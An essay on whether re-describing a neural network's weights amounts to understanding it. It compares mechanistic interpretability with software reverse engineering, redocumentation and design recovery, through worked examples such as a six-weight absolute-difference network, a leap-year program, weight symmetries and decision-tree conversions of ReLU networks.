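# Whether re-describing a neural network's weights amounts to understanding it

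## What is in a trained network, and what interpretability research says about it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, which are set by an automatic procedure called training. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Some descriptions rewrite the network's arithmetic in another notation. Others use terms such as "car detector" or "absolute difference", which appear nowhere among the numbers. Researchers disagree about which of these descriptions amount to understanding the network.

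Anyone who has a network's weights and knows how the network combines them has a complete and exact description of its computation. They can work out the output for any input and record every intermediate value. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, yet says the numbers "don't add up to an explanation". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei acknowledges that when staff at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded, look inside its models, they see "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that somehow carry out cognitive tasks. Both pieces appeared in 2025. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* listed the mechanisms of these systems among the questions that remain highly debated.

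### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Many authors write "parameters", which also includes a few other fixed numbers, such as constants added to the sums, but the difference does not affect what follows. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of which unit feeds which, together determine everything the network computes.

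An activation is a value the network computes while turning an input into an output. Activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as input. If the units only took weighted sums, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. So networks also apply a nonlinear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also has a component called attention, which moves information from one position in a text to another.

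A neural network gets its weights from training. As Quanta Magazine describes it, engineers start a language model with random weights and have it predict the next word in a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. The engineers choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but they don't choose the steps the finished network follows, and nobody writes those steps down.

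### A network small enough to read

Six weights are enough to show the puzzle. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units, "hidden" meaning that they sit between input and output:

h1 = ReLU(x − y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

output = h1 + h2

The weights into h1 are 1 and −1, the weights into h2 are −1 and 1, and the weights into the output unit are both 1. For the input (3, 5), the first hidden unit gets 3 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The second gets 5 − 3 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The hidden values are therefore (0, 2), and the output is 2.

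Now compare two descriptions of this network:

- The weights are 1, −1; −1, 1; and 1, 1, with ReLU at the two hidden units.
- The network computes the absolute difference between x and y.

The two descriptions agree on every input. When x is at least as large as y, h1 equals x − y and h2 equals 0; when y is larger, h2 equals y − x and h1 equals 0. Either way, their sum is the absolute difference between x and y. So a reader could derive all of the second description's information about the network's behaviour from the first with a little algebra. Most people would still say they learned what the network does from the second description rather than the first. The second makes it obvious that swapping x and y doesn't change the output and that the output is zero only when the inputs are equal. It does this by using a concept, absolute difference, that the reader learned elsewhere.

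The second description also omits how the network computes its answer, since it would be just as true of a program that squares x − y and then takes the square root. A reader who wants to know how this network gets its answer needs a description between the two: one unit measures how far x exceeds y, the other measures how far y exceeds x, at most one of them is above zero, and the output passes on that value.

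All of this takes a minute for a network with six weights. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and nobody knows in advance which sentence to try.

### What researchers produce

The basic vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its unit of description is the feature, a direction in the activations of a layer. Such a direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and often just a single neuron. The interesting features respond to a property of the input that a person can put into words. For instance, one family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each neuron in the family responds most strongly to a different orientation.

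Single neurons are not always enough, because some respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The small network gives a simple case of a direction that no single neuron captures. Subtract h2 from h1 and the result is always x − y, the signed difference, which neither hidden unit holds alone. (The network makes no use of that quantity in its output, which is a first warning that finding a feature and showing that it matters are separate jobs.)

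A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, a car-detecting neuron uses features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In an example from Amodei, a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

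A large model has far too many features for people to name by hand. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large set of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By Amodei's account, Anthropic later found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to write down what features mean. One of them represents "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean that most have yet to be found.

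The most ambitious output of interpretability research would be a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a full specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch algorithms. For the small network, it is easy to write a line of pseudocode: return abs(x − y).

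### "Mechanistic interpretability" and the compiled program

Much of this work is called "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the phrase to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened. At the time, the dominant method for image networks was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a given output, and many researchers had come to distrust it. Olah has recalled a senior colleague at Google telling him that all interpretability was "bullshit". He wanted a name that would distinguish his own goal, which was to understand how a network's weights map to algorithms. Language researchers had been doing related work under other names since at least 2016.

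Researchers have since used the phrase for work that doesn't share that goal. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish several usages. In the strictest, mechanistic work must identify causes inside the network by showing how some internal values produce others. In a looser one, any inspection of weights or activations qualifies, and some people apply the label to all interpretability research. The "mechanistic" label is therefore poor evidence that a paper explains anything.

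The name "mechanistic interpretability" came with a comparison to software. Programmers write source code, with named variables and readable steps, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions. Reverse engineers who lack the source code work backwards from the binary. Olah had already compared networks to code in a 2015 blog post. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability as trying to recover a transformer's detailed computations, much as a programmer might try to turn a complicated binary into readable source code. Nanda defines the field in nearly the same way in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular guide for newcomers.

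*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) sets out the parallels most fully. The first two columns below follow it, except for the last row, which comes from a talk Olah gave in February 2023. The third column applies the parallels to the small network.

| Ordinary program | Neural network | The small network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
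| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Two inputs, two ReLU units, one sum |
| Memory | Activations | 0 and 2, for the input (3, 5) |
| Variable | Neuron or feature | h2, how far y exceeds x |
| Source code | None | abs(x − y), if someone works it out |

Olah's argument for optimism compares networks to computer programs. Nobody could understand a large program by trying every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Reverse engineers can still understand the program because its code is a finite description that covers all the inputs. A network's weights are also such a description, and so a possible route to understanding, "if we can somehow understand them". The argument depends heavily on that condition. A statement like y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer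 has to work that out for each location in memory. Similarly, a weight only describes how strongly one activation affects another, so it means little to someone who does not know what those activations represent.

In his 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah showed a grid of weights from an image network. The grid conveys almost nothing on its own, but the pattern makes sense once the audience knows that the weights run from a detector for right-facing dog heads to a detector for a dog's head and neck. The head excites the later unit only when it appears on the side where a head should be. Olah compared the pictures that researchers attach to such units to variable names. The talk also includes the most obvious difficulty with comparing a network to a compiled binary, which is that a binary once had source code, whereas training turns an objective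 into weights with nothing like source code in between.

### Explaining or restating

Some of these outputs may explain a network, while others only restate it. A same-level restatement is a description that computes the same thing as the original in another form, without adding higher-level concepts. Writing the six weights as two matrices is an example. Saying that the network computes the absolute difference goes further because it adds a concept. Software engineers make a similar distinction between redocumentation, which gives a new view of a program at the same level, and design recovery, which uses outside knowledge to help find higher-level abstractions.

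There is evidence that restating a network can sometimes explain it, and that added concepts can fail to explain it because they are wrong. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the equations of small transformers in a "new but mathematically equivalent" form and report that this let them make sense of those models. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers suspect neurons that seem to detect some meaningful object have turned out, on a closer look, to be doing something else.

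Researchers have no agreed test for settling such cases. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers in their field did not agree on how to evaluate its work. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues suggested treating claims about circuits as falsifiable predictions. Someone who understands a circuit, they argued, should be able to say what will change when the weights change. Four years later Bereska and Gavves still called the notion of a feature "elusive" and the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members have not settled what they study or how.

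Researchers routinely test claims about how a network works by editing it and observing what changes, but the results can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which strong evidence placed a concept in one part of a model, yet researchers could alter the model's knowledge of it by changing another part. In other cases, they switched off a component and different components took over its function.

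Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard, reserving the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that some researchers demand a complete causal path from input to output through the intermediate values. Few have adopted this standard, which would exclude most of the field's early results. The choice of test matters even for a network with six weights. The description "it computes the absolute difference" is enough if understanding means being able to predict the output without running the network, but not if it means tracing the complete causal path, because the description mentions neither hidden unit. Tracing that path requires the longer account of what h1 and h2 each measure.

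## Documentation and design recovery in software engineering

Software engineers often have to explain programs that other people wrote, using documentation that no longer matches the code. By the late 1980s they had several names for this work, including reverse engineering, restructuring, redocumentation and design recovery, and used these terms in conflicting ways. Chikofsky and Cross (1990) defined the terms in *Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery*, and later writers widely cited their definitions.

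"Reverse engineering" began as a hardware term. *GRASP/Ada* (Cross, 1991), a report to NASA, includes a longer version of the taxonomy written with Chikofsky and Charles May. The report describes engineers taking finished products apart to work out their designs, often to build a copy. Software engineers usually want to understand a program's design well enough to repair, extend or replace it, and seldom need a copy.

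### The 1990 definitions

The IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reprints the original wording. Four of the definitions bear on explanation:

- Reverse engineering means analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and to represent it "in another form or at a higher level of abstraction".
- Restructuring is a change "from one form of representation to another at the same relative level of abstraction". The system must behave as before.
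- Redocumentation is a kind of restructuring. Its result is equivalent to the original and offers "an alternate view intended for a human audience".
- Design recovery is a kind of reverse engineering that adds "domain knowledge, external information, and deduction or fuzzy reasoning" to what the engineer observes in the system. Its aim is to find higher-level abstractions that the system alone would not reveal.

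A domain is the part of the world that a program deals with, such as income tax or airline bookings.

Because the first definition uses "or", an engineer can reverse-engineer a program either by redrawing it as a diagram or by working out that it books airline seats. Readers therefore can't tell from "we reverse-engineered it" which of these was done, and the same is true when the object is a neural network.

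Cross ties levels of abstraction to the stages of building software. Requirements specify what a system should do, a design specifies how it will do it, and the implementation is the working code. Descriptions at the same level can differ in how much detail they give, which Cross calls the degree of abstraction. For example, one design might list only the main modules while another spells out every algorithm.

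### One program, described several ways

Suppose an engineer receives this program with no documentation. The percent sign gives the remainder of a division, so 7 % 4 is 3.

```
p(a){if(a%400==0)return 1;if(a%100==0)return 0;if(a%4==0)return 1;return 0;}
q(a,b){t=0;while(a<b){t=t+365+p(a);a=a+1;}return t;}
```

A pretty-printer, which is a tool that lays out code for easier reading, would turn it into something like this:

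```
p(a)
    if a % 400 == 0: return 1
    if a % 100 == 0: return 0
    if a % 4 == 0:   return 1
    return 0

q(a, b)
    t = 0
    while a < b:
        t = t + 365 + p(a)
        a = a + 1
    return t
```

Another tool could draw a call graph, a diagram of which functions call which others. Here the graph would be a single arrow from q to p. Both the listing and the graph are redocumentation, because a tool can produce them from the code by fixed rules.

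A restructured version might merge the three tests in p into one:

```
p(a)
    if (a % 4 == 0 and a % 100 != 0) or a % 400 == 0: return 1
    return 0
```

Checking that the two versions of p always agree requires some logic but no knowledge of what the program is for. Cross gives a similar example, in which an engineer who does not know the program's purpose converts a series of "if" statements into a "case" statement, which selects among several options.

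A recovered design would state that p determines whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, and that q counts the days from 1 January of year a to 1 January of year b. The word "year" does not appear in the code. A reader infers it by recognising 365 and knowing that century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The output fits this reading. For the inputs 2000 and 2004, q returns 1461, but for 1900 and 1904 it returns 1460, because 1900 was not a leap year.

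The recovered design also raises the question of whether the program handles the year 1500 correctly, which the bare code would not have prompted. The program gives 1500 a length of 365 days, but Europe was then using the Julian calendar, in which it had 366. This is a bug if the program is meant to match dates in old European records, but correct if it deliberately extends the modern calendar backwards. The code is the same in both cases, so the answer has to come from someone who knows what the program is for.

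Cross lists four levels at which a person can understand software, taken from the program analysis researchers Harandi and Ning. The last column applies them to the calendar program.

| Level | What the reader understands | The calendar program |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The basic constructs | Remainders, comparisons and a loop |
| Structure | How the constructs relate | q calls p on every pass through the loop |
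| Function | What the program does | It counts the days between the starts of two years |
| Domain | Why, given where the program runs | Perhaps a bank uses the count to work out interest |

According to Cross, redocumentation tools generally stop at structure. Going from structure to function takes "a conceptual leap", and going from function to domain takes another. A complete design recovery would even reconstruct the original programmer's decisions, including which alternatives they rejected and why. Here, that would mean finding out why the programmer used a loop to count year by year when a formula could give the total at once. The code doesn't include the reason, and Cross says anyone who wants such reasons will probably have to guess.

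### Biggerstaff's test and the airline seat

*Design recovery for maintenance and reuse* (Biggerstaff, 1989) describes design recovery as drawing on code, any existing documentation, personal experience and general knowledge about the problem and its domain. *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) proposes a test for whether someone understands a program. A person passes if they can explain the program's structure, its behaviour, its effects on its surroundings and its relation to its domain "in terms that are qualitatively different from the tokens" of its source code. Tokens are the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem* (1994) gives the test in almost the same words.

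Their example is a line of code:

```
if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat)
then reserve(seat, customer)
```

If a program requests a seat on a flight and, when one is available, reserves it for the customer, a person would say that it "reserves an airline seat". Biggerstaff and colleagues consider this a different kind of statement from the code, not just a shorter one. The code has a narrow, fixed vocabulary that suits a compiler, while the English phrase is deliberately loose and connects to what people already know about the world, for example that two passengers can't have the same seat.

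Biggerstaff and colleagues say that anyone who wants to maintain or reuse a program needs the code, the human description and the links between them. Someone who has only an English summary, such as "this program reserves airline seats", doesn't know which line to change when the program double-books a seat. They use the term "concept assignment problem" for the task of discovering the human concepts and matching them to the parts of the program that carry them out.

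The example makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the code already contains words like "seat" and "flight". With neutral names it becomes:

```
if (x = f(y)) && g(x)
then h(x, z)
```

The computer would do exactly the same thing, but a reader could just as well take this for a program that lends library books or assigns hospital beds. Rugaber, in *The use of domain knowledge in program understanding*, describes a similar thought experiment and credits it to Biggerstaff. Rugaber thinks a whole program would be difficult or even impossible to understand if every name were replaced at random and all comments and indentation were removed. That may be too strong as a general rule, since the calendar program had no useful names either and the number 365 was enough to identify it. But few programs contain such a recognisable number.

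### Why matching concepts to code takes plausible reasoning

Biggerstaff and colleagues distinguish concepts about programming, such as sorting a list, from concepts about the world, such as reserving a seat or, in the software that aims a tank's gun, "acquire target". A tool can recognise a sort by looking for a particular pattern of operations, much as a compiler recognises a valid statement, often by deduction.

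Biggerstaff and colleagues argue that deduction can't identify these concepts because nothing connects arithmetic and data handling to airline seats in advance, and the same operations could serve any number of purposes. No algorithm or set of inference rules can therefore match code to purpose with complete confidence. The analyst has to collect clues until one reading is well enough supported, which they call plausible reasoning. They add that people facing a large, unfamiliar program start by reading the names and comments. This fits their account, although they give no figures.

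A few lines of algebra prove that the small network from the previous section computes a mathematical concept, the absolute difference between its inputs x and y. If x and y are the ages of two people, "age gap" is a better description of the output. Establishing that description requires knowing where the inputs came from, which can't be worked out from the six weights.

Biggerstaff and colleagues list names, comments, the grouping of related statements and common design conventions as clues inside the program. Concepts the analyst has already identified are also clues. For example, finding the table that lists a computer's running tasks makes it easier to find the scheduler that uses it. Clues outside the program include manuals, domain experts and books. Rugaber explains that a program's own documentation is rarely enough because programmers change the code without updating the documents,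 and much of the relevant knowledge is too broad to write down for each program. A tax program does simple arithmetic, for instance, but changing it to follow a new law takes extensive legal and financial knowledge.

Domain knowledge can also mislead. Rugaber notes that a program may lack something the domain leads a reader to expect, or include something unrelated, such as a chequebook balancer in a tax package. He treats the domain as a source of expectations that the analyst must confirm or reject in the code.

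### DESIRE

Biggerstaff and colleagues built a set of tools called DESIRE (Design Information Recovery Environment) to help with concept assignment. Most of the tools left the user to work out the concepts. They drew call graphs, answered queries such as "which functions use this variable?", and included a slicer, which displays only the parts of a program that involve the items the user has selected. A more experimental component, DM-TAO, was meant to suggest concepts automatically.

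Their main example comes from a debugger, a program that helps programmers find faults in other programs. A user finds a block of variables with names like "brkpts" and "brkat". Even someone who knows nothing about debuggers could guess that the variables belong together, since blank lines set the block apart and the names are similar. Debuggers let a programmer set a breakpoint, a place where the program under test should pause. A debugger typically does this by saving the original instruction at that place and replacing it with one that interrupts the program, then restoring the original when the interruption comes. A user who knows this expects to find one variable that holds the saved instructions and another that holds their locations, and "brkpts" and "brkat" fit that expectation.

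The user then looks for the functions that set and restore breakpoints, and checks each candidate by reading its code. The function that runs when a breakpoint interrupts the program doesn't appear in the debugger's call graph, because the hardware calls it directly. The user finds it by searching outside the graph for functions that use the same breakpoint data. The call graph is accurate, but only someone who knows how debuggers work would realise that a function is missing from it.

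DM-TAO was an attempt to automate some of this reasoning. Its builders represented a domain as a network of concepts and clues joined by weighted links. When DM-TAO found enough clues for a concept in a piece of code, the concept's score rose above a threshold and DM-TAO proposed it. User feedback then adjusted the weights.

In one test, the researchers went through three files of about 600 lines from a windowing system and listed the 27 human concepts that mattered most for understanding the data. DM-TAO found 20 of them and gave three false positives. Its domain model contained only 20 of the 27, so it apparently found every concept it had been given and none of the other seven. This is a good result for matching known concepts, but it is little evidence that DM-TAO can discover new ones. The test was also small, came from the domain where DM-TAO had its richest training data, and used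 an answer key that its developers wrote. The researchers called their experiments "promising but not yet definitive".

The rest of DESIRE was used more. By 1992 it was running at more than a dozen sites in seven companies, on programs of up to 220,000 lines. The evaluation relies on feedback from these users, mostly early adopters, and does not compare them with programmers who worked without the tools.

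### What redocumentation is good for

Experience with DESIRE suggests that redocumentation is more than clerical work and is useful even with little design recovery. Biggerstaff and colleagues report that many users were under pressure to get unfamiliar code running quickly and did as little recovery as they could. They printed overviews, ran queries on the parts that failed and used the slicer to trace the problem. The slicer was popular, while DM-TAO was never used outside the laboratory. These users brought their own knowledge to the code, but they mostly wanted the software to give them a better view of it.

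Cross cites an estimate that understanding programs may account for as much as 90% of the cost of maintaining them, and a study in which reading code was a more cost-effective way to find errors than two kinds of testing. If engineers spend that much effort on reading, even a modest improvement in layout could save a lot of money. Cross's project generated diagrams that mark the loops and branches in a program's text. In 1991 his team was still collecting evidence from university courses on how well the diagrams worked.

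A diagram generated from the code has another advantage over one that a designer drew before the code existed, because programs drift from their original designs over time. Cross points out that the generated diagram may lack some of the designer's ideas, but what it does show should be true of the current program.

Redocumentation can also cover more than single functions. In *Structural Redocumentation*, Wong, Tilley and colleagues (1995) argue that most documentation describes algorithms and data structures, while engineers who maintain large, old systems have a greater need for an overall picture of the architecture. They propose using redocumentation to produce that picture, which they say promises to extend the useful life of such systems. Rugaber and Clayton say more generally that an engineer's choice of representation greatly influences whether reverse engineering succeeds.

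Rugaber says that tools based only on the programming language do well with "what" questions, such as where a variable occurs, and badly with "why" questions, which relate a program to its purpose. Restructuring can even make "why" questions harder to answer. Cross cites a warning that automatic restructuring may leave a program's comments meaningless. The program would run just as well, but a maintainer would have lost some of the best clues to its purpose.

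### Cases on the border

The line between redocumentation and design recovery is less clear than the definitions suggest. The call graph of the calendar program, for example, leaves out the loop, the remainders and the number 365. Cross defines an abstraction as a model that summarises detail, and by that definition the graph is much more abstract than the code. But it adds no concept from the domain, and someone who saw only an arrow from q to p couldn't tell whether the program handled dates or payroll. Cross acknowledges that the two activities "may overlap considerably", because a tool can generate such diagrams by fixed rules, which makes them redocumentation, but engineers also regard them as design documents.

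Names raise the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer renames p "is_leap_year" and q "days_between". The new names contain most of the recovered design, yet the change seems to count as redocumentation under the definition, because the program keeps all its detail, does exactly what it did before and is easier for people to read. The names also came from outside the code, and the computer can't check them, so p would still return 1 for 2000 if the engineer had called it "is_prime", even though 2000 isn't prime.

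So a description can leave out detail without adding concepts, or the reverse. To judge whether a description is true, it is more useful to know where its content came from. Cross says that redocumentation takes its information from the system alone, apart from choices about presentation such as the layout of a diagram. Anyone can therefore check a call graph against the code. To check "is_leap_year", a person also needs to know the rule for leap years, and to check that the program calculates interest for a bank, they need to know something about the bank.

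This division isn't neat either. Recognising a sorting routine takes programming knowledge that isn't in the code. Someone can still prove from the code that the routine puts its output in order, but they can't prove a claim about its purpose that way.

The same comparison works for neural networks. Writing the small network's six weights as two matrices resembles pretty-printing. A diagram of which units feed into which others resembles a call graph. Calling a unit in an image network a "car detector" resembles renaming p, because no weight changes and the new information is in the name. The person who chooses that name has less information than a software maintainer does, because training produces no variable names or comments. But they still have the network's inputs and outputs, and can test whether the unit responds to cars.

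## Exact restatements of a network, and whether a change of form can explain

A tool can reformat a program without any information about what the program is for, and people can rewrite a network in the same way. Some rewrites change many of the network's numbers or replace the list of weights with something that looks quite different, but leave every output unchanged. None of them adds a concept such as "absolute difference" or "car", so they are a good test of whether a change of form can explain anything without new concepts.

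### Rewriting the weights

The simplest rewrite changes the order of the hidden units. In the small network that computes the absolute difference between x and y, h1 measures how far x exceeds y, and h2 measures how far y exceeds x. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from 1, −1; −1, 1; 1, 1 to −1, 1; 1, −1; 1, 1. The output is still the sum of the same two values. A layer of 20 units has 20! orders, or about 2.4 quintillion, and the network computes the same function in all of them.

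ReLU units can also be scaled. Multiply the weights into h1 by 10 and the weight out of it by 0.1:

h1 = ReLU(10x − 10y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

output = 0.1 × h1 + h2

For the input (5, 3), h1 is now 20 instead of 2, but the output is still 2. This works because ReLU(10z) always equals 10 × ReLU(z), and the same is true for any positive factor. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, each hidden unit can be rescaled by its own factor, but the method fails for some other nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid.

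A change of basis replaces a set of activations with combinations of them. In the small network, someone could record s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2 instead of h1 and h2. This loses nothing, because h1 is (s + d)/2 and h2 is (s − d)/2. For the input (3, 5), the hidden values (0, 2) become s = 2 and d = −2. The output is s, and d is the signed difference between the inputs. A person could make this change without knowing anything about distances, yet it separates the value that determines the output from one that doesn't affect it.

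*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows where a network's weights allow changes of basis. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix W1 and the next multiplies the result by W2, with no nonlinear function in between, then replacing them with gW1 and W2g⁻¹ leaves the output the same for any invertible matrix g, because g⁻¹ undoes g. A ReLU between the layers rules out most of these changes because it acts on each unit separately, but attention allows them. A transformer calculates how strongly one position in a text draws on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and a change of basis in one can cancel a change in the other. What the network computes therefore gives no reason to attach a meaning to, say, the third number in a query. A change of basis can still be very useful to a reader. Researchers used one, the Fourier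 transform, to work out how a small network adds numbers.

Any account of what a network computes should at least remain true under these rewrites. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that a quantity which changes under such a rewrite is a property of one choice of weights, not of the function the network learned. For example, "h1 has the largest incoming weights" is false of the original small network and true of the scaled one, although both compute the same function.

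Some researchers have gone in the opposite direction and recovered weights from a network's behaviour. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites work by Rolnick and Kording, who showed that the boundaries where units switch on and off can be enough to reconstruct certain ReLU networks, apart from the order and scale of their units. This is reverse engineering in the ordinary sense, but it produces a list of weights, and the researcher would still have to work out what the network does.

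### From weights to a list of cases

A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off and passes its sum along unchanged when it is on. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to weighted sums of weighted sums, which simplify to one linear formula. A linear region is roughly a set of inputs that share such a formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies several definitions in use that are not equivalent. The small network has two regions, one where x is larger and the output is x − y, and one where y is larger and the output is y − x.

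A list of regions can also take the form of a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a general method for this conversion. The questions are whether the first unit is on, then whether the second is, and so on through the layers. Each path ends in a "leaf" that holds the linear formula for that combination of answers.

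The small network has two hidden units, so its tree starts with four leaves. If x − y is above zero, then y − x must be below zero, and there is no need to ask about the second unit. If x − y is not above zero, the answer is y − x, which also gives the correct output of zero when x and y are equal. That leaves two branches:

```
if x > y:   return x − y
otherwise:  return y − x
```

This is close to a textbook definition of the absolute difference. Many readers would recognise it faster in this form than as six weights, even though the conversion used no knowledge of the concept.

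Aytekin also tried the method on a network trained to return the square of a number x, using 5,000 examples with x between −2.5 and 2.5. The network had four hidden units, so the full tree had 16 leaves, but many of the tree's questions were redundant. For instance, if x is below −1.16, it must also be below 0.32, so the second question is unnecessary. Removing the redundant questions left five leaves. The table gives the formula for each, with a worked example.

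| Range of x | The network's formula | Sample x | Network's output | True square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | −2 | 4.12 | 4 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | −1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | 2 | 4.11 | 4 |

The table makes several of the network's faults easy to see. Aytekin points out that the boundaries are not symmetrical around zero, so the network does not treat a number and its negative alike, even though they have the same square. It also returns negative numbers for some inputs, though a square is never negative. And because the last formula continues in a straight line, the network would give about 32 as the square of 10. All of this follows from the weights, but few people would notice it there. Calling these results faults requires the outside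 knowledge that the network was supposed to compute squares.

### How fast the list grows

Twenty ReLU units have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible on/off patterns, but most may never occur. If the units form one layer and the network has two inputs, each unit divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line, and is on at one side and off at the other. The first line splits the plane into two regions. Each later line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the second line adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and the twentieth at most 20. Each region has a single pattern, so at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 patterns can occur.

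*On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives the general formula for a single hidden layer. With n units and m inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). For 20 units and two inputs, this is 1 + 20 + 190, which is again 211. With 20 inputs it is the full 1,048,576, and even a small image provides far more inputs than that.

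According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the maximum number of linear regions is exponentially higher for deep networks than for shallow ones with the same number of parameters. Ordinary networks may have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that when a network is close to the maximum, a small random change to its weights removes most of the regions. It also finds that in networks with a single input, each neuron adds only a roughly constant number of regions on average. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a given network's regions is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

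Aytekin acknowledges that a first layer of 64 units would alone produce at least 2^64 branches, too many to write down. One suggestion is to remove the leaves that no training example reaches. The smaller tree would match the network on familiar inputs but would no longer be an exact restatement. In another of Aytekin's examples, a network that sorts points into two crescent shapes, some regions contain no training data. Removing the leaves for those regions would hide what the network does with unusual inputs, which is often what people most want to know.

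More recent methods have the same problem. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends exact conversion to more types of network and makes it faster, but the number of nodes in the full tree still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The paper describes the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand", and size is only part of the reason. People like decision trees because each question usually concerns one property, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain amount. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026), which contrasts trees with ReLU networks, notes that such questions divide the inputs into boxes. In a converted tree, each question asks whether a weighted sum of all the inputs is above some threshold, which for a photograph could mean a sum over every pixel.

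Monke and colleagues also use their trees to check other explanations. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input mattered to a network's output. Monke and colleagues calculated importance directly from the exact tree and got different results. In test cases where the right answer was known in advance, only their method gave that answer. They warn, fairly, that "importance" has more than one meaning, so such a comparison can favour whichever meaning its designers prefer.

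### The argument against restatement

The difficulty with large trees suggests a more general argument:

1. An explanation must give its reader something that the weights file did not.
2. A same-level restatement has the same content as the weights file.
3. So a same-level restatement explains nothing.

The argument is meant to cover everything from a reordered list of weights to a Python program that repeats the network's arithmetic line by line. It is clearly right in some of these cases, since nobody learns how a network works by seeing its weights in a different order.

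The first premise is too strict if "something" means information about the network that can't be derived from the file. The absolute difference follows from the six weights, so "it computes the absolute difference" would not be an explanation either. A mathematical proof would also fail to explain, because its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Only facts from elsewhere would qualify, such as the fact that x and y are people's ages. A more reasonable reading requires only that an explanation give its reader something they could not easily have got from the file. A restatement might do that even if its content is the same.

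The premise about equal content is true of reordering and scaling but not of decision trees, which are equivalent to the network only in their outputs. Replacing h1 with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5, gives the network three hidden units but leaves its two-branch tree unchanged, so a reader can't tell from the tree which version it came from. Deleting h2 from the original network lowers the output for (3, 5) from 2 to 0, and a reader who has only the tree could not have predicted this, because h2 does not appear in it.

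This correction doesn't help the restatement much, because leaving something out of a description doesn't add anything to it. It does matter to researchers who want an explanation to trace causes through a network's intermediate values, because the simplified tree has lost the values they would need to trace.

### The reformulation objection

The main objection to the argument is that two descriptions can have the same content and still differ in what a person can work out from them. Most people who went to school can multiply 48 by 27 on paper, but few could multiply XLVIII by XXVII without first converting the numbers. In *Symmetry and Reformulation*, the philosopher Josh Hunt uses Arabic and Roman numerals as one of several examples of how a change of form can improve understanding.

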